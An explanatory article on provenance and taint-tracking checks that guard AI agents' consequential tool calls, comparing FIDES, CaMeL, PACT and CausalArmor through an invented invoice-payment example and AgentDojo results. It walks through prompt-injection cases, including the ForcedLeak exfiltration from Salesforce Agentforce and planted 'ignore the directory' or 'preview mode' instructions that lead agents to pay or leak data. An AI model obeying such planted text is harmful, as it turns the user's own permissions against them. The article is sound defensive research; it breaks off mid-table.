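# Provenance checks before an AI agent takes a consequential action

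## What does it mean to check where an agent's action came from?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call, which names a function to run and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads on its next turn. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information (a web search, a file read), and execution tools, which change something outside the agent (a file write, an email, a command).

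An agent's action is consequential if it could do damage or would be hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting data, or messaging a customer. Provenance is the record of which sources a value or decision came from and how the system derived it. Just before a consequential action runs, a provenance check compares this record with a rule about which origins are acceptable for that action. The software then lets the action run, sends an alert, holds the action until somebody decides, or refuses it.

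Agents need such a test because they work for one person but read text that many other people wrote. The same model that can pay a user's bills also reads the user's inbox, which anyone can send messages to.

### Borrowed authority

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads while working for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can add hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

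The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Older software can keep commands and data apart. For instance, a database that uses parameterised queries will never run text typed into a customer's name field as a command. Developers can train models to prioritise the user's instructions and can mark outside text as data. David C grants that marking makes attacks harder, but argues that prompt injection may never get the complete fix that databases got.

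Long before language models, security engineers called this kind of failure a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a person who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

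Every permission in that story was genuine. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the engineers who had licensed it to write in its own directory, and it had no way to keep the two separate. Hardy rejects the obvious patches. A ban on writing to other directories would break legitimate uses, and a special rule for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler could have opened the debugging file only on the user's authority.

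An agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has access to the user's mailbox and payment account, and it takes names, numbers and directions from text written by strangers. When a planted instruction leads to a payment, the bank receives a valid request from software the user authorised. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because no engineer can give the model the clean separation that would have protected the billing file.

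Researchers at Noma Security documented a case of this in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents, and named it ForcedLeak. They reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and published it that September. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the demonstration. The researchers put instructions into a public web form that adds sales leads to the customer database. When an employee asks the agent to process such a lead, the agent gathers email addresses from the database and sends them to an outside server. The person who filled in the form had no rights over the database, but the employee did. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*) that its patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses.

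### The invoice

In an invented example used from here on, a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier. The agent finds the invoice in the user's email. The invoice lists an amount of 4,200 dollars and an account number ending in 7731. Anyone could have sent that email, so it counts as untrusted. The user's company also keeps a supplier directory that only its finance staff can edit, so the directory counts as trusted. Its entry for the supplier has a different account number, ending in 2046. The agent proposes the call `pay(account, amount, memo)`, where the memo is the short text that appears on the bank statement.

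If the agent fills in 7731, the money may go to a thief, or it may go to the supplier, since companies change banks and directories go out of date. A provenance check shows that the number in the call came from text that anybody could have written. This doesn't determine which number is right, but it is reason enough to look again before the agent sends 4,200 dollars.

The directory holds no amounts, so the agent can only take the amount from the email. A rule against untrusted values in payments would therefore make the task impossible. Whether an origin is acceptable depends on the argument, so the check should require the account to come from the directory but may accept an amount from the email, perhaps up to a limit.

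An attacker could exploit this set-up in two ways. The email might contain an instruction, such as to ignore the directory because the bank details have changed. Or it might contain no instruction, only a false account number where invoices normally print one. Kim and colleagues list this second attack separately, as malicious data injection, and give attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as an example. In this case, the agent follows the user's request to pay the invoice but uses the false account number printed on it.

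### Sources, sinks and taint

A source is where data enters the agent. The sources in the invoice example are the user's request, the email and the directory. A sink is the tool call where data can do harm, here `pay`. A label is a tag on data that records how far to trust it (integrity) or who may read it (confidentiality). The email gets a low-integrity label and the directory gets a high-integrity one. The directory might also get a confidentiality label, since the company would not want its suppliers' bank details sent to outsiders.

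Taint is a mark on data that derives from an untrusted source. Suppose the agent copies 7731 from the email into its notes, and an hour later copies it from the notes into the call. The number is still tainted, although the agent wrote the notes itself. If copying removed the taint, an attacker could make a value look untainted just by getting it copied once.

When the check finds a tainted account number at the sink, the software can respond with an alert or a hold. An alert notifies a person or a monitoring system but does not itself stop the payment. A hold suspends the payment until a person or a further check decides whether it should go through. A bank transfer may be impossible to recall, so an alert can easily arrive too late to help.

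These ideas come from research on ordinary computer systems. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns every piece of data to a security class and orders the classes to determine where data may go. For example, data may move from a public class to a secret one, but not the reverse. The classes form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both. A result computed from two inputs therefore always has a definite class, and the same method works for labels on an agent's data. The classes can also represent trust instead of secrecy, in which case the model forbids data from flowing from an untrusted email to a payment.

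Taint tracking is a simpler version of the lattice with only two classes, tainted and untainted. The programming language Perl has it built in. Perl treats a value from a web form as tainted, along with any variable computed from it, and stops the program before a tainted value reaches a dangerous command. Programmers adopted taint tracking to defend against attacks such as SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form.

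Perl can do this because it can follow a value through each step of a program. A language model has no such steps to follow. It takes in the email and the directory entry together and outputs an account number, and nothing in the surrounding software shows which of them it used. In the invoice example, one can compare the account number's digits with those in each source, but that comparison can't show whether the email led the model to pay today instead of at the end of the month.

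Influence is also weaker than justification. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in the agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. The invoice email influences every part of the proposed call, because without it the agent would not be making a payment. The email is decent evidence for the amount but poor evidence for the account. A check that stopped every action influenced by untrusted text would stop every invoice payment, including legitimate ones.

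### Why the check sits at the action

Many companies try to stop the attack earlier, by scanning emails and web pages for planted instructions before the model reads them. This is difficult partly because agents read all the time, and most of what they read is harmless. Even a malicious email does the user no harm until the agent acts on it. The filter has to judge all of this text without information about what the agent will later do with it, whereas a check at `pay` has to judge only one call, with the arguments already filled in.

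Attackers can also adapt to filters by rewording a message that fails and trying again. David C warns against lists of known bad phrases because an attack can be paraphrased in infinitely many ways. This argument is based on how the models work rather than on test results, but it is hard to see how a filter that matches phrases could overcome the problem. Filters that use a trained classifier are less brittle, though an invoice whose only fault is a wrong account number still contains nothing for them to detect.

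An opinion piece from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues for guarding the action because "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". It proposes that every consequential call must pass a contract written in ordinary code. In its example, the contract rejects any invoice above $50,000 and sends other invoices above $10,000 to a person, so it would reject a $1.2 million payment proposed by a fooled agent. The method requires the action to be a structured call with named arguments. If the agent wrote "please pay Acme" in prose, only another language model could interpret it, and an attacker could fool that model too.

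By design, however, this contract does not depend on why the agent proposed the action. That may be good enough for the invoice, since a rule that compares the account with the directory would catch 7731 without any record of provenance. Where a trusted list of right answers exists, direct comparison is simpler. But often there is no such list. For example, nobody keeps a register of every person who might properly receive a forwarded report, or of every file an agent might properly delete.

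A list can also be wrong, as it was in ForcedLeak. According to O'Reilly, the outside server used an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's trusted list, and the researchers registered it again for about five dollars. A rule about permitted destinations would have let that request through. If Agentforce had kept a record of origins, there would have been a reason to stop the request, because the instruction to send the data came from a form that a stranger had filled in.

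A stricter rule based on origin is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. David C credits this rule to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the agent loses the `pay` tool when it opens the supplier's email, because the supplier has no right to spend the user's money. This is safe, but the agent can't pay the invoice. A provenance check at the action is meant to let the agent keep the tool, with each use judged by the origin of its inputs.

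### Delay and false alarms

Stopping every consequential action would also be safe, and Salesforce took a step towards that in the same summer as ForcedLeak. Its *Security Advisories* of 14 and 25 August 2025 list ten Agentforce actions that now need a person's confirmation, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce cites the risk of prompt injection, and the later notice warns that agents will "more frequently ask you to confirm an action". The confirmation requirement depends only on the type of action, so a customer who wants an order cancelled gets the same question as one whose agent has read a planted instruction.

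Checking provenance lets the software ask the user less often, because it can hold only the calls whose origins are wrong for them. It will still raise some false alarms, which are alerts, holds or refusals on actions that the user wanted. If the supplier really has moved to the account ending in 7731, the hold on the invoice is a false alarm, even though the check worked as its designers intended. Each false alarm takes somebody's attention, and people who see many of them may begin to approve actions without reading, a problem known as alert fatigue.

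The check also delays the agent, and consulting a second model takes longer than looking up a label. A slower, more careful trace can still save time if it clears harmless calls that a crude one would hold for a person to review. A program can look up a label before the user notices any pause, whereas a held invoice waits until somebody in finance opens it, which may be Monday if the hold begins on a Friday evening.

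## How does a system record which inputs led to a tool call?

The software around an agent can fairly easily label each email and directory entry when it fetches it, and each tool call before running it. Between these points, the language model reads all the labelled text and writes new text that has no labels, so a system that records provenance needs a rule for labelling what the model writes.

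Researchers have tried using one label for the agent's whole conversation, one for each stored result, or one for each argument of a call. Labeling smaller units lets more harmless payments through, but whoever sets up the system has to make more decisions.

### One label for the whole context

The context is all the text the model reads on a given turn, including the user's request, earlier tool calls and their results. The simplest method gives the context a single label and updates it by a join rule. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write T for trusted data and U for untrusted data:

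```
T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U
```

The symbol ⊔ is the join, which in Denning's lattice gives the lowest class above both inputs. U sits above T because data may only move upwards. Software can safely treat trusted data as untrusted, but not the reverse.

Anything the model writes gets the label of the whole context, since any part of the context may have influenced it. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. In the invoice example, the labels change as follows.

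| Step | New text | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to pay the invoice | T | T |
| 2 | The model proposes an inbox search | T | T |
| 3 | The search returns the invoice email | U | U |
| 4 | The model requests the supplier's directory entry | U | U |
| 5 | The directory returns the account ending in 2046 | U | U |
| 6 | The model proposes paying 4,200 dollars to 2046 | U | U |
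| 7 | The user asks for a rent payment and types in the landlord's account number | T | U |
| 8 | The model proposes the rent payment | U | U |

The directory entry in step 5 gets a U even though only finance staff can edit the directory, because the agent had already read the email when it chose which entry to request. The email could have steered it to a different supplier. If the agent had opened the directory first, the entry would have kept its T. The payment in step 6 would still get a U, because the model wrote it after reading the email.

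A check that requires T for payments refuses both step 6 and step 8, although both payments are correct. This is over-tainting, in which taint spreads to so much of the context that nearly every later action looks suspect. After the agent reads one email, every later payment in the conversation is suspect, including a rent payment to an account that the user typed in. The rent payment is suspect because the email could have contained an instruction to change the landlord's account number, but the label is the same whether or not it did.

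Costa and colleagues measured how checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injected attacks. Their agent, running on GPT-4o, completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without a check. With one label for the context and a check before each consequential call, it completed 37.5%, even though these runs contained no attacks.

Confidentiality labels cause a similar problem. A label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and the join of two labels keeps only the people in both. Suppose the finance staff may read the directory, while the supplier and one member of the finance staff may read the email. Text based on both may go only to that one person. If the whole context had a single label, the agent couldn't write a payment memo, because the supplier will read the memo on its bank statement.

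### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Over-tainting starts when the email enters the context, so one remedy is to keep it out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) summarises a design that does this, the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern uses two language models: a planner that reads the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and cannot call tools. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

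The agent could pay the invoice in four steps:

1. The planner searches the inbox. The software stores the invoice as `#email` and returns that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the total due in `#email`. The software stores the answer as `#total`.
3. The planner looks up the supplier in the directory. The entry is trusted, so the planner can read the account number, 2046.
4. The planner proposes `pay(2046, #total, "Monthly invoice")`. The software replaces `#total` with 4,200 and runs the call.

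Suppose the email contains an instruction to ignore the directory. Only the quarantined model reads it, so the planner's context stays labeled T and the agent can still pay the rent. The quarantined model has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a false total.

This protects the planner's choice of actions but not the data those actions use. The planner could also use the quarantined model to get the account number, then pass `#account` to `pay`. Malicious data injection would then send the money to 7731 without any planted instruction. To catch this, the software must also keep a label on each variable.

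CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds these labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planner reads only the user's request and writes the entire task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email  = find_email("invoice from the supplier")
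amount = ask_quarantined("What is the total due?", email)
entry  = look_up_directory("the supplier")
pay(entry.account, amount, "Monthly invoice")
```

The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Here, `entry.account` comes from the directory and `amount` comes from the email. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example payment rule that requires both the recipient and the amount to be free of taint. That rule would refuse this invoice because the amount came from the email.

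Since the program exists before any tool runs, its text already shows where each argument will come from. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, follows the labels through the program's assignments and gives each computed value the least trusted label among its inputs. It can reject a plan before the agent opens any email. If the planner had written a program that took the account number from the quarantined model, CaMeLoT would catch it at this stage. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. Some of the rest depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can open a shared file.

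The record's accuracy depends on how well the interpreter can track data through the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that exceptions and dynamic typing, which CaMeL inherits from Python, make data flows hard to analyse. It recommends a small purpose-built language instead.

CaMeL's planner never reads tool results, so it can't use them to choose its next step. The program it writes can include branches prepared in advance, such as one for invoices above a limit. But if the user says "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the planner can't write the program.

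Costa and colleagues designed their own system, FIDES, to be less strict. It hides a field of a result only if reading that field would worsen the label on the planner's context. The directory entry stays visible, and the date of the email might too, while the body becomes a variable. The planner may also read a variable, but then its context becomes U and the agent can no longer make payments that require T.

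FIDES also lets the planner ask the quarantined model a question about the email without opening the email itself, and restrict the answer to yes or no. The label on the answer then records its type as well as its trust, because a yes or no carries one bit of information and free text can carry any amount. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. Suppose the user wants the invoice paid only if the email confirms that the goods have shipped. A false email can change the answer from no to yes and trigger the payment too early, but it cannot supply the account number or give the planner new instructions.

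### What hiding costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, with and without the check before each call. To measure security, they paired each task with every attack in the same environment, using a planted message that named the agent's tools. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, including the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column counts successful attacks, excluding cases the benchmark misjudged.

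| Agent | Email and calendar | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| One label, with check | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no check | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with check | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text prevented most of the attacks, but 21 still succeeded when nothing checked the labels. The planner could open a variable, read the planted message and act on it. A version that could not open variables allowed no attacks even without a check, but it completed fewer tasks than FIDES in every environment.

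FIDES with the check beat the one-label agent in every category except travel. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked, so over-tainting did little harm there. FIDES still required the agent to work with variables, and GPT-4o often mixed up their names. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, handled the variables better, and FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

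The difference persists with a newer model. Kolluri and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-5 completed without needing human approval. FIDES completed 57.1% and the one-label agent 43.4%. An ordinary agent completed 72.3% if a person approved every consequential action. Prudentia, the planner Kolluri and colleagues built, narrows the gap by taking the policies into account when it plans.

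The zero in the last column depends on the policy Costa and colleagues used for payments, which checked the label on the decision to call `pay` but not the labels on the arguments. If the planner had passed 7731 to `pay` inside a variable, FIDES would have recorded that the number was untrusted and still sent the money. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments. The result is good evidence that the system stops planted instructions from choosing the agent's actions, but not that it would stop a false invoice.

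Other groups have rerun CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. They did not run the model without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many failures the defence caused. In 22 tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed their plans to run, but the plans did not do what the user had asked, which points to a weak planner. In another 17, both systems refused the plan. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include a baseline. Its GPT-4o-mini agent completed 59.8% of tasks without a defence and 30.9% with CaMeL.

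### Labels on single arguments

Fan and colleagues blame much of this loss on checks that make one decision for a whole call. For example, a payment to 2046 and a payment to 7731 both contain untrusted data if both take the amount from the email. A check that only considers whether a call contains untrusted data must either refuse the legitimate payment or allow the false one. Fan and colleagues prove this formally for an email tool with a recipient and a body, where a web page is allowed to supply the body but not the recipient.

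Their system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), gives every value *v* a tag with three parts:

```
tag(v) = ⟨O, t, B⟩
```

O is the set of origins that contributed to the value. The trust level t is one of four, which from highest to lowest are TRUSTED, USER, TOOL_OUTPUT and EXTERNAL. B is the set of unresolved obligations, meaning the checks that the value must still go through before the agent can use it. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

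```
merge(⟨O1, t1, B1⟩, ⟨O2, t2, B2⟩) = ⟨O1 ∪ O2, min(t1, t2), B1 ∪ B2⟩
```

If the agent writes a memo using the invoice number from the email and the supplier's name from the directory, the memo's origins are both sources, and its trust level is EXTERNAL, the lower of the two. Taking the lower level here corresponds to taking the join of T and U. Merging never raises trust or removes an origin. Raising trust requires a separate certificate from a trusted procedure, valid only for stated kinds of argument.

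Each tool also has a contract that assigns a role to every argument. There are six roles. A target is a destination, such as a recipient, a web address or an account. A command is something to execute, a credential is a secret such as a password, and content is the text being carried. Selectors pick out an object, and control arguments change how the tool behaves. The contract sets requirements for each argument, and before the call runs, PACT tests every argument in three ways:

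```
t(v) ≥ the minimum trust for this argument
O(v) ∩ the forbidden origins for this argument = ∅
B(v) ∪ the obligations this argument requires ⊆ the obligations already met
```

Each argument's value must be trusted enough, have no origins on that argument's forbidden list, and have no outstanding checks. PACT blocks the call if an argument fails any of these tests and no certificate covers the failure.

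In the invoice example, suppose the company's contract treats the account as a target that must have at least USER trust and must not come from email. The contract treats the amount as content, which may come from outside, but requires the system to compare it with a payment limit of 5,000 dollars.

| Value and argument | Origins | Trust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 as the account | Email | EXTERNAL | Fails on trust and on origin |
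| 2046 as the account | Directory | TRUSTED | Passes |
| 4,200 as the amount | Email | EXTERNAL | Passes after the comparison with the limit |

PACT therefore allows the payment to 2046 and blocks the one to 7731, although the email influenced both. The company had to make two choices to get this result. First, it classified the amount as content. PACT's list of typical arguments puts accounts among the targets but doesn't mention amounts. A false amount also costs money, so this choice is only reasonable because of the limit. Second, the company declared the directory trustworthy. By default, PACT gives the result of an internal tool the level TOOL_OUTPUT, which is below USER, so the check would otherwise have refused the correct account too.

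The tag records the origins separately from the trust level because the level can become wrong as data passes between tools. Suppose one tool fetches a web page, another summarises it, and the agent passes the summary to a tool that changes a server's configuration. The summary may carry the level TOOL_OUTPUT, which is higher than the page's level. Its set of origins still includes the web page, so a contract that forbids web pages as an origin will block the change. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

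### How well PACT performs

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 short scenarios, supplying the correct provenance by hand. PACT blocked every attack and allowed every harmless action. Their version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only a third of the harmless actions. This shows that PACT's rule works as designed when the provenance is correct. The result is not very surprising, because they wrote the scenarios to contain exactly the mixture of trusted and untrusted arguments that PACT separates.

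The AgentDojo runs are a harder test because the software had to infer roles and provenance itself. Across five models, PACT completed between 18.6% and 46.4% of tasks, compared with 11.3% to 30.9% for CaMeL and 20.6% to 60.8% for an agent with no defence. PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL on every model, and the gap on GPT-4o-mini was 15.5 percentage points.

The security results are less informative because there were only 27 attacks, and most failed even without a defense. The undefended agents resisted between 88.9% and 96.3% of them, so only one to three attacks succeeded per model. PACT stopped all 27 attacks on three of the models. For the other two, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the results table gives 100% but the text gives 96.3%, which would mean that one attack got through.

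The comparison with FIDES is also doubtful. In these runs, FIDES never resisted more attacks than the undefended agent, whereas Costa and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded with the check on. Fan and colleagues probably did not enforce the same policies. They also say that FIDES and CaMeL judge a call as a whole, which is not quite fair. FIDES labels each argument separately, and Costa and colleagues mention a policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. One of CaMeL's AgentDojo policies checks only whether a new password came from a trusted source. PACT's clearer contribution is its set of roles, which lets software draft a contract for a new tool from the tool's description.

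Fan and colleagues tested whether roles help by replacing them with a single trust threshold for all arguments, and the results support using roles. Requiring USER trust for every argument blocked every AgentDojo attack but cut the tasks completed from 18.6% to 14.4%. Accepting EXTERNAL data for every argument restored completion to 18.6% but let more attacks succeed than roles did.

In a small but encouraging seven-day trial outside the benchmark, PACT ran on 280 calls across 15 tools. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes.

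### Who assigns the first labels

In all these systems, someone has to choose the initial labels. In FIDES, a developer wraps each tool in code that labels its results as they arrive. Costa and colleagues suggest sources for these labels. For example, the people allowed to read an email can be its sender and recipients, and mail servers can verify that a sender's address is genuine.

For their AgentDojo tests, however, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clean baseline, but a company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent read the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but never opened the untrusted description. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password, and the check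 allowed this. Yet anyone who pays money into an account chooses the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the change with one large transfer.

A label that is too cautious makes the system refuse actions the user wanted, while one that is too permissive lets attacks pass the check undetected. Suppose suppliers could update their own directory entries through a website. A thief who got into a supplier's account could enter 7731 in the directory, and every system described here would accept it as trusted. In ForcedLeak, labeling the whole customer database as trusted would have marked the planted instruction as trusted too.

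Fan and colleagues measured how errors affect PACT. When they assigned half the roles at random, it still blocked 88% of attacks and allowed 72% of harmless actions, with help from some additional global policies. Systematic errors did far more damage: PACT blocked only 40% of attacks when every target was labelled as content, and allowed only 40% of harmless actions when all content was labelled as targets. Missing information did less harm because PACT refuses a call when it lacks a specification. Too much trust in a tool's output was the only kind of error that none of PACT's other safeguards caught.

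Some systems might let software correct the initial labels. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted once a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. A classifier would pass the false invoice, and the upgrade would then mark 7731 as a trusted account number.

### Why ordinary taint tracking breaks down

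Matching the model's output against its sources is a poor substitute for Perl's step-by-step tracking because a language model often rewrites what it reads. It may write the account number in digits when the email gives it in words, or shorten the invoice's paragraph about late fees to "incl. late fee" in the memo. The new text depends on the email but may share no words with it.

The one-label method avoids this problem by tainting everything the model writes. FIDES and CaMeL avoid it by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, and they treat everything the quarantined model writes as derived from what it read. PACT lets a single model read the email and write the call, so PACT has to work out afterwards where each argument came from.

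It first looks for an exact match in the user's request or among trusted constants, and then in earlier tool results, where it would find 7731 in the email. If there is no exact match, it looks for a recognisable transformation, such as a change of format. An account number that it can't place gets a low trust level, because accounts are targets. For less sensitive arguments, it uses a language model to classify the origin. When Fan and colleagues tested this process on 20 real tools, it identified provenance correctly 77.4% of the time and roles 87.1% of the time.

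Text can also influence a tool call without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose the email comes from a dishonest supplier listed in the company's directory and tells the agent to pay that supplier twice. The account number in the second call comes from the directory, and the amount is under the limit, so both arguments pass PACT's tests. Only the decision to pay again came from the email. Fan and colleagues exclude from PACT's guarantee a similar attack in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only trusted values.

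The coarser methods do better here. A single label for the context makes the second call untrusted whatever its arguments, and hidden variables keep the planner from reading the demand. PACT completes more tasks than CaMeL partly because the model can read the email and use it to plan, but this also lets the email affect the plan.

Hidden text can still affect what the agent does if the planner asks a yes-or-no question about it or writes a program that branches on it. Researchers call this an implicit flow, whereas in an explicit flow the data passes directly into an argument. Costa and colleagues prove a formal guarantee of confidentiality that covers only explicit flows, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about the private data that influenced those calls. To prevent this, the system would in effect have to forbid every publicly visible call after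 the agent had read anything private. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, and note that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, has the same limitation.

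## How can a system estimate influence that it did not record?

Suppose again that a dishonest supplier's email tells the agent to pay the supplier twice. Both payments go to the account in the directory, so a check on the arguments finds nothing wrong with the second one. To find out why the agent proposed it, the system can delete the email from the context and test whether the agent would still propose it. If the second payment becomes very unlikely, the email was probably the cause.

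This test can detect influence even if the agent paraphrased the email or acted on it without copying anything, because the payment still becomes less likely once the email is removed. The result is an estimate, so the test will sometimes identify the wrong text or miss the right one.

### Removing one source at a time

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a check based on this idea. It divides the agent's context into the user's request, trusted material such as tool descriptions, and untrusted spans, each the result of one tool call. When the agent proposes a consequential call, CausalArmor removes the user's request and measures how much less likely the call becomes. It then puts the request back and does the same for each untrusted span.

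Normally, the user's request should be the main reason an agent makes a consequential call. When an injection succeeds, the request has little influence on the call, and most of the influence comes from one untrusted span. Kim and colleagues found this reversal in their AgentDojo runs, and CausalArmor checks for it.

The influence of a part X on the proposed call Y, in a context C, is:

```
Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)
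```

P(Y | C) is the probability that a model writes exactly the call Y after reading C. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, so the log-probability of a whole call is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A positive Δ means that X made the call more likely.

Long calls tend to get larger values of Δ simply because they contain more tokens. CausalArmor therefore divides by the number of tokens in the call, |Y|, and compares the results:

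```
score(X) = Δ(X) / |Y|

flag span S if score(S) > score(user's request) − τ
```

The margin τ (tau) sets how strict the check is. At the default of zero, CausalArmor flags a span only if it influenced the call more than the user's request did. A larger τ also flags spans that had slightly less influence than the request, and a very large τ flags every span. A low score for the user's request isn't enough by itself to flag a span, because a confused agent may propose a call that nothing in its context strongly supports.

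Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this calculation needs, and querying a large model repeatedly is expensive. CausalArmor instead uses a small proxy model, normally Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The proxy only computes how probable the agent's call is, given a version of the context.

With *n* untrusted spans, the proxy scores *n* + 2 versions of the context: the full context, one without the request, and *n* that each omit one span. No version depends on another, so the proxy can process them in a single batch, but computation and memory still grow with the number of spans.

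The scores describe what would have influenced the proxy, which is a different model from the agent. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores had a correlation of 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. They tested this only indirectly themselves, by counting the attacks that got through when they used different proxies with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

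### The invoice in numbers

Suppose the invoice email tells the agent to ignore the directory and pay the account ending in 7731, and the agent proposes this payment. It has also read a shipping notice from another company. The call is 20 tokens long, and the proxy gives these invented log-probabilities:

| Context | Log-probability of the call | Drop | Drop per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −4.0 | – | – |
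| Without the user's request | −10.0 | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Without the invoice email | −24.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| Without the shipping notice | −4.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Removing the request makes the call about 400 times less likely, while removing the email makes it nearly 500 million times less likely. With τ at zero, CausalArmor flags the email, because 1.00 is above the threshold of 0.30, and does not flag the shipping notice. If the company raised τ to 0.30, the threshold would fall to zero and CausalArmor would flag the notice too.

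Suppose the email is honest and the agent proposes the correct payment, 4,200 dollars to 2046. The amount still comes from the email, so the email has a substantial score. If the request scores 0.50 and the email 0.40, the payment passes. But if the agent also writes the invoice number and a late fee in the memo, the email's score might rise to 0.60, and CausalArmor would flag the payment.

The user wants this payment and all its details are correct, but it depends more on untrusted text than on the user's request. A high score shows that the agent relied heavily on the email, but not whether it took facts from the email or followed instructions in it.

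### After a flag

CausalArmor doesn't refuse a flagged call or hold it for a person. It cleans the context and lets the agent try again:

1. A second language model rewrites each flagged span. It sees the user's request and the name of the tool, and its prompt says to remove instructions and keep the relevant facts.
2. The software replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged span with a placeholder.
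3. The agent reads the cleaned context and proposes a new call, which then runs.

A mistaken flag therefore does little harm. The cleaned email should still contain the amount of 4,200 dollars, so the agent can propose the same payment again after a short delay.

The second step deals with reasoning that the attack has already affected. In one banking test, a user asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase. A planted passage claimed that the file was in "preview mode" and that the agent had to send a transaction to unlock it. Cleaning removed the passage, but the agent had already written in its notes that it must make the payment, and it then made it. When its notes were masked, the agent went back to updating the rent. Across all experiments, masking reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

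In the published algorithm, the new call runs without a second test, so stopping an attack depends entirely on the cleaning. This is a weakness against malicious data injection. If the invoice contains a false account number but no instruction, the email will still get a high score because 7731 appears nowhere else. CausalArmor will flag it, but the cleaning model will find no instruction to remove and will probably keep the number as a relevant fact. The agent can then propose the same payment, and the money will go to the thief. Holding the payment for a person to review would give the company a better chance of stopping it, but mistaken flags would then delay legitimate payments.

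### How well CausalArmor works

Kim and colleagues ran their hardest test on DoomArena, a benchmark in which a language model plays the attacker. They ran 115 retail customer-service tasks with five random seeds. The attacker could read the conversation between the customer and the agent, plant text in the product catalogue, and delete information the agent needed. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

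| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate | Time relative to no defence |
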